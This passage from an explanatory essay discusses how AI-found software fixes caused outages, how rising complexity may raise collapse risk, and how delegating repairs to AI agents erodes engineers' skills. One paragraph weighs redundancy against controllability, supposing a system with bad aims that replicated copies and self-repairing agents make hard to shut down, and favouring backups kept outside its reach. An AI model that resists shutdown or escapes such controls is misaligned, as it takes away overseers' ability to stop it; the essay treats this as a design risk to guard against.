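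The hypothesis is less certain than its wording suggests. Even a small, constant yearly risk of collapse adds up to near certainty over an indefinite period, so the real claim is that the risk grows. Manheim accepts that this rests on assumptions, including that new technology keeps favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system and that weaknesses stay hard to find. If weaknesses became easy to find, technology could become sturdier as it became more complex.

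AI may be making hidden flaws easier to find. The fixes behind November's outages were for real flaws that models had found and people had missed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini he hopes the flood of fixes will peak and then slow down as companies deal with the underlying problems. In that case, the outages were a side effect of making software sturdier. But the fixes also broke things nobody expected, so hidden dependencies were still hard to find even when security flaws weren't. Fixes can keep making software sturdier and causing unexpected failures for years, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

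The two kinds of harm also call for different precautions, which sometimes conflict. A company worried about breakdowns would want spare copies in several places, automatic restarts, and agents that can repair each other without waiting for a person, but all of these would make a system with bad aims harder to stop. Guarding against such a system requires few copies and a switch that reliably turns them off, but then pressing the switch by mistake would cut off every hospital that uses the system. The best compromise is probably to keep the backups and the power to restore them outside the system's reach, as Railway did, and to have a simpler substitute ready for when the system is off.

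### Losing the skill to repair

Falling back on a simpler system only works if somebody can still run it. Manheim notes that techniques disappear when older workers leave, and that this is one reason a society can't easily go back to an earlier technology. Handing repairs to AI could speed up this loss of skills, because people learn to fix systems mostly by fixing them.

For example, 20 engineers might deal with 400 faults a year, or 20 each. If agents then take over 95% of the faults, each engineer is left with about one a year, and it will be one the agents couldn't fix. Engineers who joined after the change will never have practised on easy ones. After ten years, the company may have nobody who remembers how the system worked before the agents rewrote it.

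The evidence on this is thin. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to deal with more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. The cuts left fewer people to make repairs, which is easier to reverse than a lost skill. A company can hire more engineers in a few months, as Bank of America did with its contractors, if people with the skill still exist.

AI could also help preserve the skill. Agents can write down every repair in more detail than a busy engineer would, and use past failures to train new staff. Aircraft carrier crews practise constantly, which keeps them competent at emergencies they seldom meet. But practice takes time away from work that earns money, and it is hardest to justify when the agents haven't failed for years. A company could test its staff by turning its agents off for a day and having people run everything, preferably while it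 is still sure it can restart the agents.
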